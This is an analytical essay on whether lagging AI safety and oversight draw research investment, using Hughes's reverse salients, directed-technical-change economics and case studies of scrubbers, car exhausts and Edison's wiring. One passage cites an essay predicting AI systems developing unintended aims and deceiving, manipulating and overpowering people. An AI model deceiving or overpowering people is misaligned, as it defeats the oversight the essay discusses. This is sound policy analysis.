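# Do lagging safety and oversight attract or repel research investment? Technological bottlenecks and AI

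## What a reverse salient is, and when unsafe technology counts as one

A reverse salient is a part of a technological system that has fallen behind the rest and holds back the growth of the whole. The term comes from the American historian of technology Thomas P. Hughes (1923–2014), who used it in print in 1976 and made it widely known with *Networks of Power* (1983), a history of electrification in the United States, Britain and Germany. Hughes found that inventors concentrated on the lagging parts of a growing technology instead of spreading their effort evenly.

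The idea is relevant to artificial intelligence (AI) because AI systems' abilities have grown faster than methods for testing them, monitoring them and preventing harm. If this lag works like those in the electrical networks Hughes studied, it should attract money and talent on its own. Otherwise, AI may keep growing for a long time despite the lag. Which outcome is more likely depends on details of Hughes's account that people tend to leave out when they borrow his term.

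### From a lagging part to a solvable problem

In a 1985 American Heritage interview, *We Get the Technology We Deserve*, Hughes recalled taking the image from a college lecture on the First World War battle of Verdun. The instructor called a deep German bulge into the French line a reverse salient, and the French concentrated their strength on correcting it. Military historians rarely use the phrase, but the image of a long, ragged front matched what Hughes saw in the history of invention.

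Hughes's account begins with a system that people are building toward some goal. *From Deterministic Dynamos to Seamless-Web Systems* (Hughes, 1991) counts investment banks, regulatory agencies and public opinion among the components of an electric power system, along with turbines and high-voltage grids. The system builders are the inventors, engineers, managers and financiers who set the system's goals and develop and expand it, with different groups in charge at different stages. *Reconfiguration, Contestation, and Decline* (Sovacool, Lovell and Ting, 2018) repeats Hughes's figurative description of such systems as “goal-seeking”. The goals belong to the builders, who may want different things from the same system.

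Hughes wrote that as the system grows, "some components fall behind or out of line" (quoted in the magazine strategy+business). A component can fall behind without getting worse, because the components around it have changed. The magnetic compass, for example, worked well on wooden ships, but in the nineteenth century shipbuilders switched to iron hulls and later installed electric motors, and both disturbed it. Better guns then made compass errors more serious, because a faulty reading threw the shot further off at longer range.

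Before inventors can fix a lagging component, such as a ship's compass, someone has to turn the lag into what Hughes called a critical problem, meaning a specific, solvable one. In Invention & Technology's *How Did The Heroic Inventors Do It?* he defined these as problems whose solution allows a system to become more efficient, larger or more complex. For the compass, the problem was to find north without relying on magnetism. An intensifying arms race supplied research money, and by the eve of the First World War several inventors, including the American Elmer Sperry, had introduced gyrocompasses, which depend on the rotation of the earth.

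The gyrocompass fixed a problem in the ship without changing the rest of it. Hughes called such inventions conservative. Sometimes no repair works, and a radical invention replaces the system instead. Thomas Edison's direct-current networks could not carry power far at a tolerable cost, largely because of the copper in the wires. Dedehayir (2009) recounts in *Bibliometric study of the reverse salient concept* that Edison tried a three-wire layout and storage batteries, which helped somewhat, before a different system, alternating current, overcame the limit. Builders who neglect a lag therefore risk someone else solving it with a system that makes theirs obsolete.

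The history of invention shows this crowding. Nikola Tesla and four others, working in the United States, Germany and Sweden, patented motors and generators for polyphase alternating current almost simultaneously. *Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system* (2020) notes that inventors also solved the hard problems of generators, transformers and light bulbs independently and simultaneously. These coincidences are fair evidence that the inventors were responding to the state of the system, and that the absence of any one of them would not have delayed the result much.

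### Bottlenecks and focusing devices

Hughes told American Heritage that "bottleneck", the word most people would use, was "too rigid, too simple" for a front that advances in one place and falls back in another. Dedehayir distinguishes the two terms more usefully. A bottleneck limits output, but it becomes a reverse salient only when people want more from the system than it allows. A reverse salient need not be a machine. Dedehayir cites a study of mobile music in Japan and Korea in which the reverse salient was the set of institutions that managed copyright.

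Dedehayir and Mäkinen (2008), in *Dynamics of reverse salience as technological performance gap*, proposed measuring a lag as the difference in performance between a leading part and a trailing one. They studied the personal computer from 1996 to 2006. Games trailed the central processor by up to 2,300 megahertz, though that gap shrank in the later years, while their gap with the graphics processor kept growing. Sales of personal computers still grew a great deal over the decade, so a wide gap does not prove that the lagging part is a binding constraint, meaning a limit that is stopping growth now. The gap between an AI model's safety and its ability would be hard even to measure, because the two have no common unit.

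The economist Nathan Rosenberg described a similar pattern before *Networks of Power*. In *The Direction of Technological Change*, Rosenberg (1969) argued that the wish for profit cannot explain why engineers work on one problem this year and leave twenty others, because every firm always wants lower costs. He argued that an imbalance between connected parts draws their attention to a particular problem. He called anything that directs the search in this way a focusing device.

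High-speed steel is one of his main examples. At the Paris Exposition of 1900, the American engineer Frederick W. Taylor and his associates showed cutting tools made of a new alloy. The tools took heavy cuts at 80 to 100 feet per minute, up from a previous maximum of 18 to 22 in hard material. Existing lathes had been adequate for the older tools but could not exploit the new ones, because their frames could not bear the strain and their other components could not run fast enough. Over the next decade manufacturers redesigned the frame, the transmission and the controls, and their improvements went well beyond what the steel required. Operators could now change speeds by shifting a lever instead of using a primitive cone pulley.

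In another of Rosenberg's examples, the lagging part is a safety device. Better engines made cars faster, and faster cars led to better brakes. The need for better brakes was “painfully obvious to all automotive engineers (if not to all drivers)”. Drivers can't make much use of extra speed if they can't stop, so this danger is closely tied to the performance buyers pay for, though many other dangers are not.

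Rosenberg argued that, even with focusing devices, industrial societies solve only a small fraction of the problems they could solve, namely some of those that people happen to formulate and pursue. The response to an imbalance also depends on who notices it. Rosenberg suggested that imbalances had prompted less invention in agriculture than in industry because farmers, who met the problems daily, lacked the training to solve them. Many remedies had to wait for agricultural colleges and for sciences such as genetics and soil chemistry.

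### A barrier to what?

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie applied Hughes's idea to the guidance of nuclear missiles in *Missile Accuracy* (1987), and qualified it in two ways.

MacKenzie pointed out that what counts as a barrier depends on the goal. Small errors in a gyroscope hold back a missile meant to destroy a hardened silo. If the target is a city, the same gyroscope is good enough, and the missile may lag in reliability or cost instead. Engineers who treat a reverse salient as a plain fact about the machine are taking the goal for granted. People who disagree about the goal will also disagree about what is lagging, and testing the hardware cannot resolve that disagreement.

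MacKenzie also argues that people tend to call a problem critical when it is one they can solve. Hughes retells the case of Charles Stark Draper, whose laboratory pursued the greatest possible accuracy in missile guidance. Draper and his colleagues chose problems that fitted their interests and skills. They themselves believed that the laboratory's history had biased it toward accuracy, at times at the expense of reliability and cost. Other laboratories and manufacturers, working with government agencies, put reliability and cost first.

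Independent inventors did something similar on purpose. As a young man, Sperry followed new patents in the gazette of the US Patent Office because they showed where other professionals were working, and hence where invention was likely to succeed. He began in arc lighting, where patents rose from eight in 1878 to sixty-two in 1882, according to Invention & Technology. This is a sensible way to choose a problem, but it sends newcomers to fields that are already crowded. A lag with no promising approach may attract hardly anyone, however much damage it does.

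### Unsafe AI and the goals of its builders

AI safety research is technical work meant to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. It includes alignment, the attempt to make a system pursue the aims its developers intend, and interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model when it produces an output. It also includes evaluation, which means testing what a model can do and how it behaves, before or after release, and oversight, the means by which people or other systems watch, check and correct what an AI system does. One method of oversight is debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018. As *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) describes it, two systems argue opposite sides of a question, a human judge picks the winner, and training rewards the winner. The method rests on the assumption that it is easier to argue for the truth than for a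 falsehood. Capability research is work meant to make AI systems able to do more, faster or more cheaply.

When oversight lags far behind what AI systems can do, whether the lag is a reverse salient depends on the builder's goal. It is one if the goal is AI that people can use widely without serious harm, because the builder can't reach that goal until somebody closes the gap. A builder who wants revenue or the most capable model is held back only if the danger limits growth. This could happen because customers may refuse to trust the product with their files or money, or a government may forbid its sale. Otherwise, the builder can reach the goal with unsafe AI, and Hughes's account gives no reason to expect many inventors to work on the problem.

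In *The System Must Be First*, a chapter of *American Genesis* (1989), Hughes portrayed system builders as pursuing their goal whether it helped or harmed society. AI companies presumably hold several goals, and people within a company may rank them differently. A company's declaration that safety is critical is weak evidence of that ranking, and its actions when safety work slows it down or reduces its sales are better evidence.

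MacKenzie's warning about solvable problems also applies here. A laboratory that is good at training models will tend to describe the danger as one that better training can fix, and a firm that sells tests may see mainly a shortage of tests. Either description may be right, but each partly reflects the skills of the people who give it.

A danger can also become a reverse salient late, without getting worse. Dedehayir cites a history of the plastic PVC in which the successive reverse salients were difficulty processing the material, product quality, worries about the health of people exposed to factory effluent, and finally the discovery that vinyl chloride, the raw material, causes cancer. The gas was no more dangerous in 1974 than in 1950, but that year American regulators ordered employers to cut workers' exposure from 500 parts per million to 1. After that, a factory that could not contain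 the gas had a production problem as well as a health problem.

### Failures that people predict

The compass, the lathe and the PVC factory had observable faults, but many fears about AI concern systems that do not exist yet. A better term for the problems behind these fears is "presumptive anomaly", which the historian Edward Constant used in *The Origins of the Turbojet Revolution* (1980). He defined it as a case where the existing technology has not failed, but scientific reasoning indicates that it will fail or work badly under some future conditions, or that a radically different system would work much better.

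In the late 1920s, propellers and piston engines worked well and were getting better. But aerodynamic theory implied that a well-streamlined aircraft could approach the speed of sound, and that a propeller would lose efficiency there because its blade tips move faster than the aircraft and reach the speed of sound first. Theory also suggested that engineers could build gas turbines far more efficient than the poor ones they had. Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany set out to build jet engines because of such predictions. Von Ohain's engine powered the first turbojet flight in August 1939. Piston-engined aircraft were still improving at the time, and one had set a new world speed record that April.

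Funders can easily postpone spending on a failure that nobody has suffered yet, and money for Whittle's jet engine came slowly. He applied for a patent in 1930 and let it lapse in 1935, when the British Air Ministry declined to pay the £5 renewal fee.

*High-level hopes for AI alignment*, an essay on the blog Cold Takes, makes an argument of the same form. It says that if developers use today's “black-box trial-and-error” to build AI that can automate scientific and technological progress, there is a substantial risk that the resulting systems will develop unintended aims and will deceive, manipulate and overpower people. The essay thus predicts that a development method people find adequate now will fail under conditions they have not yet met.

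The argument about future AI is harder to check than Whittle and von Ohain's was. Their theory let them calculate speeds and efficiencies, and a doubter could check parts of it on a test bench. The AI argument rests on reasoning about what training rewards and on experiments with existing models, and no accepted theory predicts the level of ability at which a given safeguard stops working. A person can therefore accept the form of the argument and still put off acting on it. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* does roughly this. It advises policymakers and researchers to spend most of their time on more urgent risks, and adds that laboratories must eventually deal with the existential ones if they want to develop generally intelligent systems. That advice relied on the judgement that AI firms were not very close to a system that could threaten humanity,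 and AI has since advanced fast enough to make that judgement uncomfortable to rely on.

### The trouble with hindsight

Hughes's cases may be hard to learn from because historians identify reverse salients in hindsight. They find many inventors working on the lamp filament or the transformer, see that the system grew once somebody succeeded, and call that part the reverse salient. They seldom come across lags that attracted nobody, because those left few patents and no famous company. This makes the claim that reverse salients attract inventors nearly true by construction.

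Sovacool and colleagues, who want to extend this tradition of research, concede that its theories may overemphasise success and underemphasise conflict and failure. Rosenberg wrote of his own evidence that historical examples “by themselves prove nothing”.

Hughes identified one reverse salient without the benefit of hindsight. When an interviewer asked him in 1985 for an example in present-day technology, he named the disposal of waste from nuclear power plants. Four decades later, the United States still has no permanent repository for the spent fuel of its power reactors, although the federal government spent billions of dollars on a proposed one at Yucca Mountain in Nevada. The plants store the fuel on site and keep running. Perhaps the waste held the system back less than Hughes supposed, or perhaps it did hold the system back and the effort to solve the problem failed for political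 reasons. Either way, the case gives little reason to expect that a recognised lag will soon be fixed.

A partial answer to the objection is to choose cases by the lag and the harm, and only then check how much research followed. The cases will then include dangers that killed people for decades while few researchers worked on them, as well as dangers that inventors fixed quickly. If the neglected cases differ from the solved ones in who suffered or who could profit from a remedy, that difference is a clue to why some dangers attract research and others don't, which a list of successes would hide. It also helps to rely on what people wrote about a hazard before anybody had dealt with it.

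The answer is only partial because historians can study neglect only where somebody counted the dead or held an inquiry, and worse neglect may have left no record. The cases are also few and differ in many ways.

### Four questions and three outcomes

Four questions make it possible to compare cases from different centuries and industries:

- Did the lag stop growth? A hazard can be dreadful and still not be a binding constraint, if people go on building, buying and using the technology regardless.
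- Who bore the harm? It may fall on the builders and their customers, or it may be external harm, which falls on people other than those who build, sell or buy the technology.
- Who gained by fixing it? The inventor may have been able to sell the remedy, or the benefit may have gone to people who paid nothing for it.
- Was there a problem that researchers could solve? Alarm and money achieve little in research until somebody can say what to work on.

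All the conditions favoured research on the ship's compass. Bad readings limited the use of long-range guns, and the navies that suffered from the errors were also the customers for a fix. Sperry could use the gyroscope to build one and sell it to them. Conditions were less favourable for vinyl chloride before 1974. Production grew, workers developed the cancers, and a manufacturer who paid to contain the gas gained little over competitors who did not. Yet engineers could solve the problem, as they showed when the new limit came into force.

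The phrase "attracts research" also conflates three outcomes: invention, where people devise solutions; research investment, where someone pays for sustained work; and adoption, where the people who run the system use the solutions. Any of these can occur without the others. Whittle had his invention years before he had substantial funding. A great deal of research money went into Yucca Mountain, but the site never received spent fuel from power plants.

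London's electricity supply in the early twentieth century is a case of adoption lagging behind invention. Greater London had 65 utilities and 49 different types of supply system, and its electricity was expensive, while Chicago had consolidated its supply into a single cheap system. A series of Acts of Parliament had kept London's supply within the old boundaries of parishes and counties. Hughes found no technical cause. British engineers were well trained and had access to American and German equipment as well as their own, so more research on generators would not have solved the problem.

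The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* similarly argues that the effects of AI in general arrive when people turn better methods into applications and those applications spread through the economy, and that each stage can move only so fast. Safeguards go through the same stages. A university group may invent a way to detect deceptive answers, and a foundation may fund ten years of work on it, but the method protects nobody until a developer runs it on the models that people use.

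## Why a lagging part attracts research in some markets and repels it in others

Buyers were ready for a better ship's compass, but PVC factories didn't become cleaner until there was a regulation. The economic theory of directed technical change helps explain such differences. It treats inventors as choosing between fields and tending to pick the one that pays better. According to the theory, a field that falls behind can become either more or less attractive to researchers, depending on what users do when they run short of what it supplies.

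### Price against market size

*Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, 2002) identifies two main forces that steer research. The price effect draws research toward scarce things, because they are expensive and an invention that makes more of them available can earn a lot. The market size effect draws it toward abundant things, because an inventor can sell an improvement to more users. When a part lags, its scarcity raises its price and shrinks its market, so the two effects pull researchers in opposite directions.

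The elasticity of substitution determines which effect is stronger. It measures how readily users switch from one input to another when relative prices change. With an elasticity of 2, users cut their relative use of an input by about 2% when its relative price rises by 1%. Inputs with an elasticity below 1 are complements, like a lathe and its cutting tools, since a workshop can't make up for a weak lathe by buying more tools. Inputs with an elasticity above 1 are substitutes, like gas and electricity for heating a house.

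A simplified example, with invented numbers, illustrates the arithmetic. Suppose the value of an AI product depends equally on its safety, S, and its capability, C, and let e be the elasticity between them. In the formula economists commonly use to combine two inputs, the price of safety relative to capability is (S/C)^(−1/e). Multiplying that price by the relative size of the market, S/C, gives the payoff to safety research relative to capability research:

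(S/C)^(−1/e) × (S/C) = (S/C)^((e−1)/e)

If there is a quarter as much safety as capability, the results are as follows.

| Elasticity (e) | Relative price of safety | Relative market size | Relative payoff to safety research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16 | 1/4 | 4 |
| 1 | 4 | 1/4 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

Safety is more expensive than capability in every row because it is scarcer. When the elasticity is 0.5, users can hardly do without safety, and its high price more than makes up for the small market. When the elasticity is 2, many users settle for more capability instead, so safety costs only twice as much as capability and research on it pays half as much as capability research. If safety slips to a tenth of capability, the relative payoff to safety research rises to 10 in the first case and falls to about 0.3 in the second. A lag therefore tends to correct itself when the two are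 complements and to grow when they are substitutes.

Acemoglu's framework is more general than this example and separates the supply of an input from the technology that makes it productive, which the example does not. The elasticity has the same role in the framework as in the example. The framework also partly answers Rosenberg's objection to explanations based on profit, because in it the profit differs from problem to problem.

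Most of Hughes's reverse salients look like complements: a navy could not make up for a bad bearing with a bigger gun. AI probably has no single elasticity, because people use it for different things. A bank that lets an AI system move money can't accept frequent unauthorised transfers in exchange for better analysis. A student who wants help with an essay may well choose the cleverer model even if its safeguards are weaker.

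### How a neglected field stays neglected

Researchers also build on earlier work in their own field. *The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues, 2012) models this in an economy with two kinds of technology, clean and dirty. In each period, every scientist chooses which kind to work on. A successful scientist improves a machine by a fixed percentage and profits from it for one period. Because the gain is a percentage, it is worth more in the field that already has the better machines.

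The payoff to clean research relative to dirty research is then the product of four ratios: the chances of success, the prices (raised to a power), the sizes of the two markets, and the levels the two technologies have already reached. Whether researchers have a problem they can solve affects the payoff through the chance of success. In the example above, a relative payoff of 4 falls to 2 if a safety project is half as likely to succeed as a capability project.

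In the model, if clean and dirty technology are substitutes and clean technology starts far enough behind, every scientist works on dirty technology. This widens the gap and makes dirty research an even better choice in the next period. The scientists are choosing rationally, since past neglect has made clean research less profitable. Without a change in policy, this continues forever.

The longer a funder waits to support safety research, the longer the support has to last. Suppose, using the same invented numbers, that the elasticity is 2, safety starts at a quarter of capability, and a field advances 10% a year when researchers work on it and otherwise stands still. Without a subsidy, all the researchers choose capability. After ten years safety has fallen to less than a tenth of capability, and the payoff to working on safety has dropped from a half to under a third of the payoff to working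 on capability. A funder who paid researchers to switch to safety at the start would have to keep paying for about 15 years before safety caught up, compared with about 25 years for a funder who started ten years later.

Once the neglected field has caught up, the subsidy can stop because scientists then profit from choosing that field. Acemoglu and colleagues find that a temporary subsidy is enough to prevent environmental disaster if the environment starts in good enough condition and the two technologies are close substitutes. The required elasticity of substitution depends on how much machines contribute to production, and is at least 1.5 if they account for a third of it. With weaker substitutes, the subsidy still redirects research, but economic growth keeps raising demand for the dirty input, so the government has to intervene permanently.

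Their result for complements shows that a field can attract plenty of research and still not prevent the harm. Scientists move to the lagging clean sector without any policy, and work on both sectors once it has caught up. But the economy cannot grow without using more of the dirty input, so it reaches disaster unless growth stops.

That result depends on dirty production doing damage no matter how good the clean technology is, which may not hold for AI. A wind farm replaces a coal plant, but a method for monitoring an AI system usually works alongside the system. It is more like equipment that cleans the exhaust of a coal plant or a car. Such equipment is a useful comparison because economists and historians have studied it closely, and because hardly anyone would buy it without outside pressure.

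### When the people harmed are not the customers

The price effect works only if somebody pays for the scarce thing. When the harm falls on people outside the sale, the price of safety need not rise, however scarce safety becomes. Phil Myers, who headed the Society for Automotive Engineers, argued in 1970 that the market needed government rules because buyers would not pay extra for a cleaner car by choice (Johnson, *Regulating and Re-regulating the Automobile*). A driver who bought a cleaner car would have paid the full extra cost and breathed nearly the same air as before.

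External harm can reverse the result of the worked example. Suppose safety and capability are strong complements for society as a whole, with an elasticity of 0.5, but buyers pay for only a tenth of what safety is worth. The relative price of safety falls from 16 to 1.6, and the relative payoff to safety research falls from 4 to 0.4. The lag now repels researchers instead of attracting them, even though the technology is the same.

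Firms already tend to spend too little on research of any kind, partly because others can copy the results. Taylor, Rubin and Hounshell (2005) note in *Regulation as the Mother of Innovation* that the problem is worse for environmental technology, because clean air benefits everyone whether they pay or not. Pollution controls are an extreme case because they produce nothing of commercial value in themselves, so the whole market for them depends on government. If this is right, inventors should show little interest in them before a government requires cleaner air and a great deal afterwards.

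### Scrubbers before and after the Clean Air Act

Coal-fired power plants emit sulphur dioxide, a gas that irritates the eyes, nose and throat and contributed to the deadly smogs of Donora, Pennsylvania, in 1948 and London in 1952. Power stations in London had used scrubbers, which remove the gas from exhaust with a material such as limestone, as early as 1926. So people knew about the harm, and engineers could reduce it, long before the US Congress provided for national air-quality standards in the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1970.

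Taylor and colleagues traced the American response through patents, public research budgets, conference papers, cost records and interviews. They built one set of 2,681 patents, issued between 1887 and 1997, from the categories a patent examiner searched when checking applications in this field. They built a narrower set of 1,237, issued between 1975 and 1996, by searching titles and abstracts.

Before 1970, inventors filed no more than four relevant patents a year, although the federal government had funded research on the problem since 1955. After 1970, they never filed fewer than 76. Over the 1970s, the number of American firms selling scrubbers rose from one to sixteen.

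The researchers then compared patenting with the timing of new laws and regulations, including one serious but failed attempt to pass a law. These events accounted for 64% of the variation in the narrower set of patents and 39% in the broader one. Public research spending accounted for only 4% of the variation in the broader set and had a negligible relationship with patenting in the narrower one.

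The jump after 1970 is much stronger evidence than these percentages. The researchers used their own judgement to mark the periods when inventors were likely to be responding to government action, which affects how well the events fit. They also could not obtain a long record of private research spending.

The 4% figure is a poor measure of what public research achieved. Patents record inventions that somebody hopes to sell, and a government laboratory may contribute in other ways. In 1972 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) funded three prototype scrubbers at a plant in the Tennessee Valley, and Taylor and colleagues call this test facility key to the scrubbers now in use around the world. Regulation also prompted some of the research spending. Utilities had sued over the 1971 standards, arguing that scrubbers were not yet proven, and the agency increased its research partly to show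 that they worked. Its research spending peaked in 1975.

Regulation affected which research was done as well as how much. In the early 1970s many inventors worked on removing sulphur from coal before burning it, but commercial methods removed less than 30% of it. In 1979 the EPA required new plants to cut their potential emissions by 70–90%. Coal cleaning alone could no longer meet the standard, and patents for it fell sharply.

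Once power companies had to run scrubbers, they also learned to run them better. Early scrubbers clogged so badly that workers sometimes cleared them with jackhammers or dynamite. Each time the total electricity generated with wet limestone scrubbers doubled, the cost of operating and maintaining them fell by about 17%. The price of building one fell by half over twenty years. Nobody would have gained this experience without a rule that made companies adopt the equipment. This is a reason to doubt a policy of funding research and waiting for the results before requiring anything.

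Patent counts are a poor measure of whether the air got cleaner. A study of individual plants, *Pollution Control Innovations and the Clean Air Act of 1990* (2001), found that the pre-1990 requirement to install scrubbers encouraged inventions that made them cheaper to operate, but found little evidence that the new patents from that period made scrubbers remove more pollution. Taylor and colleagues report that new scrubbers did become more effective over those years. Much of that improvement may therefore have come from sources other than the patented inventions. This would fit the incentives of power companies, which saved money if their scrubbers ran cheaply but gained little from removing more sulphur than the law required.

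### Car exhausts

The 1970 law set a harder target for cars. It required 90% cuts in hydrocarbon and carbon monoxide emissions by 1975, and in nitrogen oxide emissions by 1976, which manufacturers could not achieve at the time. Lee Iacocca, then a senior Ford executive, and others in the industry warned that the requirement could stop car production altogether.

Lee, Veloso and Hounshell (2007), in *Linking Induced Technological Change, Competitiveness and Environmental Regulation*, identified 2,098 car emission control patents that firms applied for between 1970 and 1998. The annual number rose steeply in the early 1970s and fell from the middle of the decade. It stayed below fifty until the late 1980s, then rose again into the 1990s as California and then Congress passed stricter laws.

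To test the connection, the researchers measured how strict the rules were by estimates of how much the equipment added to the cost of a car. Meeting the 90% target cost about $746 per car, and the standards that took effect in 1994 added about $97. Higher estimated costs were associated with more patents in the early 1970s and early 1990s, for both carmakers and their suppliers. The relationship held after the researchers accounted for overall patenting in car technology.

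The law limited emissions without naming a device, and manufacturers tried several approaches. Honda and Chrysler modified their engines, while Ford and General Motors developed different designs of catalytic converter, which turns pollutants in the exhaust into less harmful gases. The limit on nitrogen oxides eventually forced the industry to adopt converters. By the early 2000s, new cars emitted over 95% less of the three pollutants than cars without emission controls had.

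The study has no comparison with the years before 1970, so it can't show a jump like the one for scrubbers. It also measures strictness by the cost of compliance, which is awkward because that cost depends partly on what technology engineers have invented. Patents fell in the late 1970s while the equipment was getting more expensive. The researchers suggest that Congress had weakened the pressure by postponing the deadlines in 1977. That is plausible, but it was not the pattern they had set out to find. Lee and colleagues also could not tell whether the firms did more research in total or moved engineers from other projects. Such a shift would still count as redirected research, but a judgement of the policy should also consider what the other projects lost.

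### Dearer fuel and cleaner cars

A tax can make buyers pay for a harm without setting any technical standard. In *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change*, Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues (2016) examined how fuel prices affected research on cars. The study tested the main predictions of the 2012 model, which two of them had helped to develop.

The researchers followed 3,412 companies and individual inventors from 1986 to 2005. They counted patents for electric, hybrid and hydrogen vehicles as clean and patents for internal combustion engines as dirty. To exclude trivial inventions, they counted only those patented in Europe, Japan and the United States. Fuel taxes differed between countries, and different markets mattered to different firms. The researchers judged which markets mattered to each firm from where it had patented before 1986. They could then compare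 firms that faced different fuel prices in the same year.

A 10% higher fuel price was associated with about 10% more clean patents and about 6% fewer dirty ones. Higher electricity prices, which make electric cars more expensive to run, had the opposite effects, though the estimates were less precise. This contrast is useful evidence because a general rise in climate concern would not explain it.

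The study also found the path dependence that the model predicts. A firm with a 10% larger stock of past clean patents produced about 3% more new ones. For dirty patents, the increase was 5% to 6%. Firms also did more clean research if their inventors worked in countries where other firms were doing it, so a researcher in a neglected field has less earlier work to build on and fewer nearby researchers to learn from. A later review, *Green innovation and the transition toward a clean economy* (Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues, 2023), also reports evidence that firms' past research affects their choice between green and dirty innovation.

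In a simulation with fuel prices held at their 2005 level, the stock of clean knowledge overtook the dirty stock only well after 2030. A permanent 40% price rise moved that date up to 2020. The same price rise had much less effect when the researchers removed the influence of past research. Accumulated knowledge therefore slows a change of direction at first and then helps it along. The researchers describe the simulation as a rough exploration, not a forecast, so the dates are only rough indications.

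One alternative calculation found no significant effect of fuel prices on clean patents, though the researchers think its assumptions are unsuitable for these data. Government research subsidies had no significant effect on clean patents, but most of that money went to fuel efficiency, and subsidies were associated with more patents for making ordinary engines more efficient.

All three studies use patents to measure research, but the measure is imperfect. Firms keep some inventions secret, many patents are worth almost nothing, and companies and countries differ in how readily they patent. Patent counts also leave out failed projects, which may have cost as much as the successful ones. These flaws matter less when researchers compare the same field before and after a law than when they compare different fields. Patent counts would be nearly useless for AI safety, since much of the work appears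 in papers and freely available code.

### What the model leaves out for AI

In the worked example, safety had one quantity and one price, but in practice some safety work protects the buyer and some protects other people. A company that buys an AI coding agent may pay extra for one that does not delete the company's files. It has much less reason to pay for safeguards that stop another customer from using the same model to attack a hospital. Research can therefore grow quickly on the dangers that customers notice while other dangers attract little, and a figure for total safety spending would hide the difference.

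Regulators could also measure pollution. Congress could require 90% less carbon monoxide from a car's exhaust, and an engineer could check whether a device achieved it. AI safety has no equivalent unit. A law can require a developer to run tests or publish a plan, but unless the tests measure the danger well, the law may create a market for ways to pass them. The scrubber study is mild evidence of this risk, because firms that had to own the equipment worked on making it cheaper to run.

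The scientists in the model care only about profit. In practice, some people work on AI safety because the danger worries them, and foundations pay some of them to do it. This can start a neglected field, as a subsidy does, but the effect depends on how much money there is and how long it lasts.

The most serious omission concerns timing. In the model of Acemoglu and colleagues, scientists consider only the coming period's profit, while the environment deteriorates towards a point from which it cannot recover. The damage itself never makes clean research more profitable. Their main conclusions hardly change in a version of the model where environmental damage lowers production. That damage hurts clean and dirty producers alike, so it gives scientists no reason to switch fields. Some feared AI failures would similarly harm everyone at once, and too late for anyone to redirect research.

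People who don't suffer a harm themselves can still have reason to invest in preventing it if they expect a law to require them to. Scrubber patents reached one of their peaks in 1988, when Congress was considering acid rain legislation but had not passed it, and the experts whom Taylor and colleagues interviewed attributed the peak to the expected law. But the law that passed in 1990 was partly different from the one inventors had prepared for. It let power companies trade emission permits and meet much of the limit by burning low-sulphur coal, and the market that many had expected for cheaper, less thorough scrubbers never appeared. People who invest in AI safeguards ahead of regulation also risk preparing for the wrong law. Legislators had time to learn from sulphur dioxide smogs, since 22 years passed between the Donora smog and the 1970 law, but an irreversible AI failure would not give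 them that time.

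## Electrification: the cost of copper and the danger of fire

Early electric lighting needed a great deal of expensive copper, and it sometimes started fires or killed people. Inventors worked on the copper problem because nobody could sell electric light across a whole city while the wires cost so much, and no law was needed to make them do it. The danger had less effect on sales, and much of the organised work on reducing it came from fire insurers, who had to pay for the damage.

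### Competing with gas

Thomas Edison wanted to sell light to people who already had gas. Before he built his first New York power station, he sent men through the district to count the gas jets burning at each hour, up to two or three in the morning. They then went from house to house to find out how many jets each building had, how long they burned and what the light cost. Edison and his mathematician, Francis Upton, calculated block by block how thick the electrical conductors needed to be. The amount of copper required was "exceedingly large and costly", according to *Thomas Alva Edison* (1929), an authorised biography that one of his lawyers helped to write.

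Investors were already paying for the research. In October 1878 men associated with Western Union and the bankers Drexel, Morgan & Company set up the Edison Electric Light Company, which funded Edison's experiments in return for control of his patents. IEEE-USA InSight quotes a telegram in which Edison said he expected a $50,000 advance. Four days after the company was incorporated, the New York Sun published an interview in which he said he had solved the main problems of electric lighting. He did not solve them for at least another year, but Invention & Technology suggests that a less enthusiastic interview might have discouraged investors. They put up the money because they expected a large market, and Edison encouraged that expectation.

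### Why higher voltage saves copper

Electrical power is voltage times current, and the power lost in a wire is the current squared times the wire's resistance. Suppose a station sends out 11,000 watts through wires with a resistance of 0.1 ohm. At 110 volts, the current is 100 amperes and the wires lose 100² × 0.1 = 1,000 watts, about 9% of the power. At 1,100 volts, the current is 10 amperes and the loss is 10 watts. Raising the voltage tenfold therefore cuts the loss in the same wires by a factor of 100.

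An engineer could instead accept the original loss of 1,000 watts and use wires with a hundred times the resistance, which contain a hundredth of the copper. The electrical engineer Charles Steinmetz gave the general rule in *Copper Efficiency of Systems* that, for a given power, distance and loss, the copper required falls with the square of the voltage. It also rises with the square of the distance, because a line twice as long needs twice the length of wire, with twice the cross-sectional area to keep the total resistance the same.

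### Three ways to use less copper

In an American Heritage interview, Hughes named the filament as Edison's reverse salient because filaments did not last. Edison also needed a filament with high resistance to save copper. A 1-ohm lamp that uses 100 watts draws 10 amperes at 10 volts. A 100-ohm lamp uses the same power with 1 ampere at 100 volts, so its supply wires carry a tenth of the current. Edison therefore dealt with the cost of the wires partly by redesigning the lamp. EPRI Journal (1979) recounts that in trials during the late summer and early autumn of 1879, he and his staff found that carbon could provide the resistance if they enclosed it in a very high vacuum. They had a working carbon lamp that October.

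Edison settled on 110 volts. Higher voltages made the light unsteady and shocks more dangerous, according to the historian Millard (1992) in *Thomas Edison, The Battle of the Systems*. This choice limited how much copper the new lamp could save, so Edison looked for savings in the wiring layout.

In an ordinary branching layout, lamps far from the station were dimmer than lamps near it unless the main wires were very thick. In 1880 Edison applied for a patent on feeders, separate lines without lamps that carried current from the station to various points in the network. Voltage lost in a feeder did not make nearby lamps brighter than distant ones, so he could allow a larger loss there and use less copper. Lawyers in a later patent case had models of a 36-block city district to show the court. The branching layout required 803,250 pounds of copper and the feeder layout 128,739, which reduced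 the cost of copper from $23.24 to $3.72 per lamp. The models were meant to persuade a judge, so they may overstate the saving, but even half of it would have mattered to a company competing with gas.

Edison's Pearl Street station opened in September 1882 with about 400 lamps, and by the end of the year its customers had wiring for more than 5,000 lamps. *Thomas Alva Edison* reports that their bills compared fairly with gas bills. Copper was still a problem. The mains and feeders were the most expensive component of the project, according to ETHW's *Edison and Pearl Street*.

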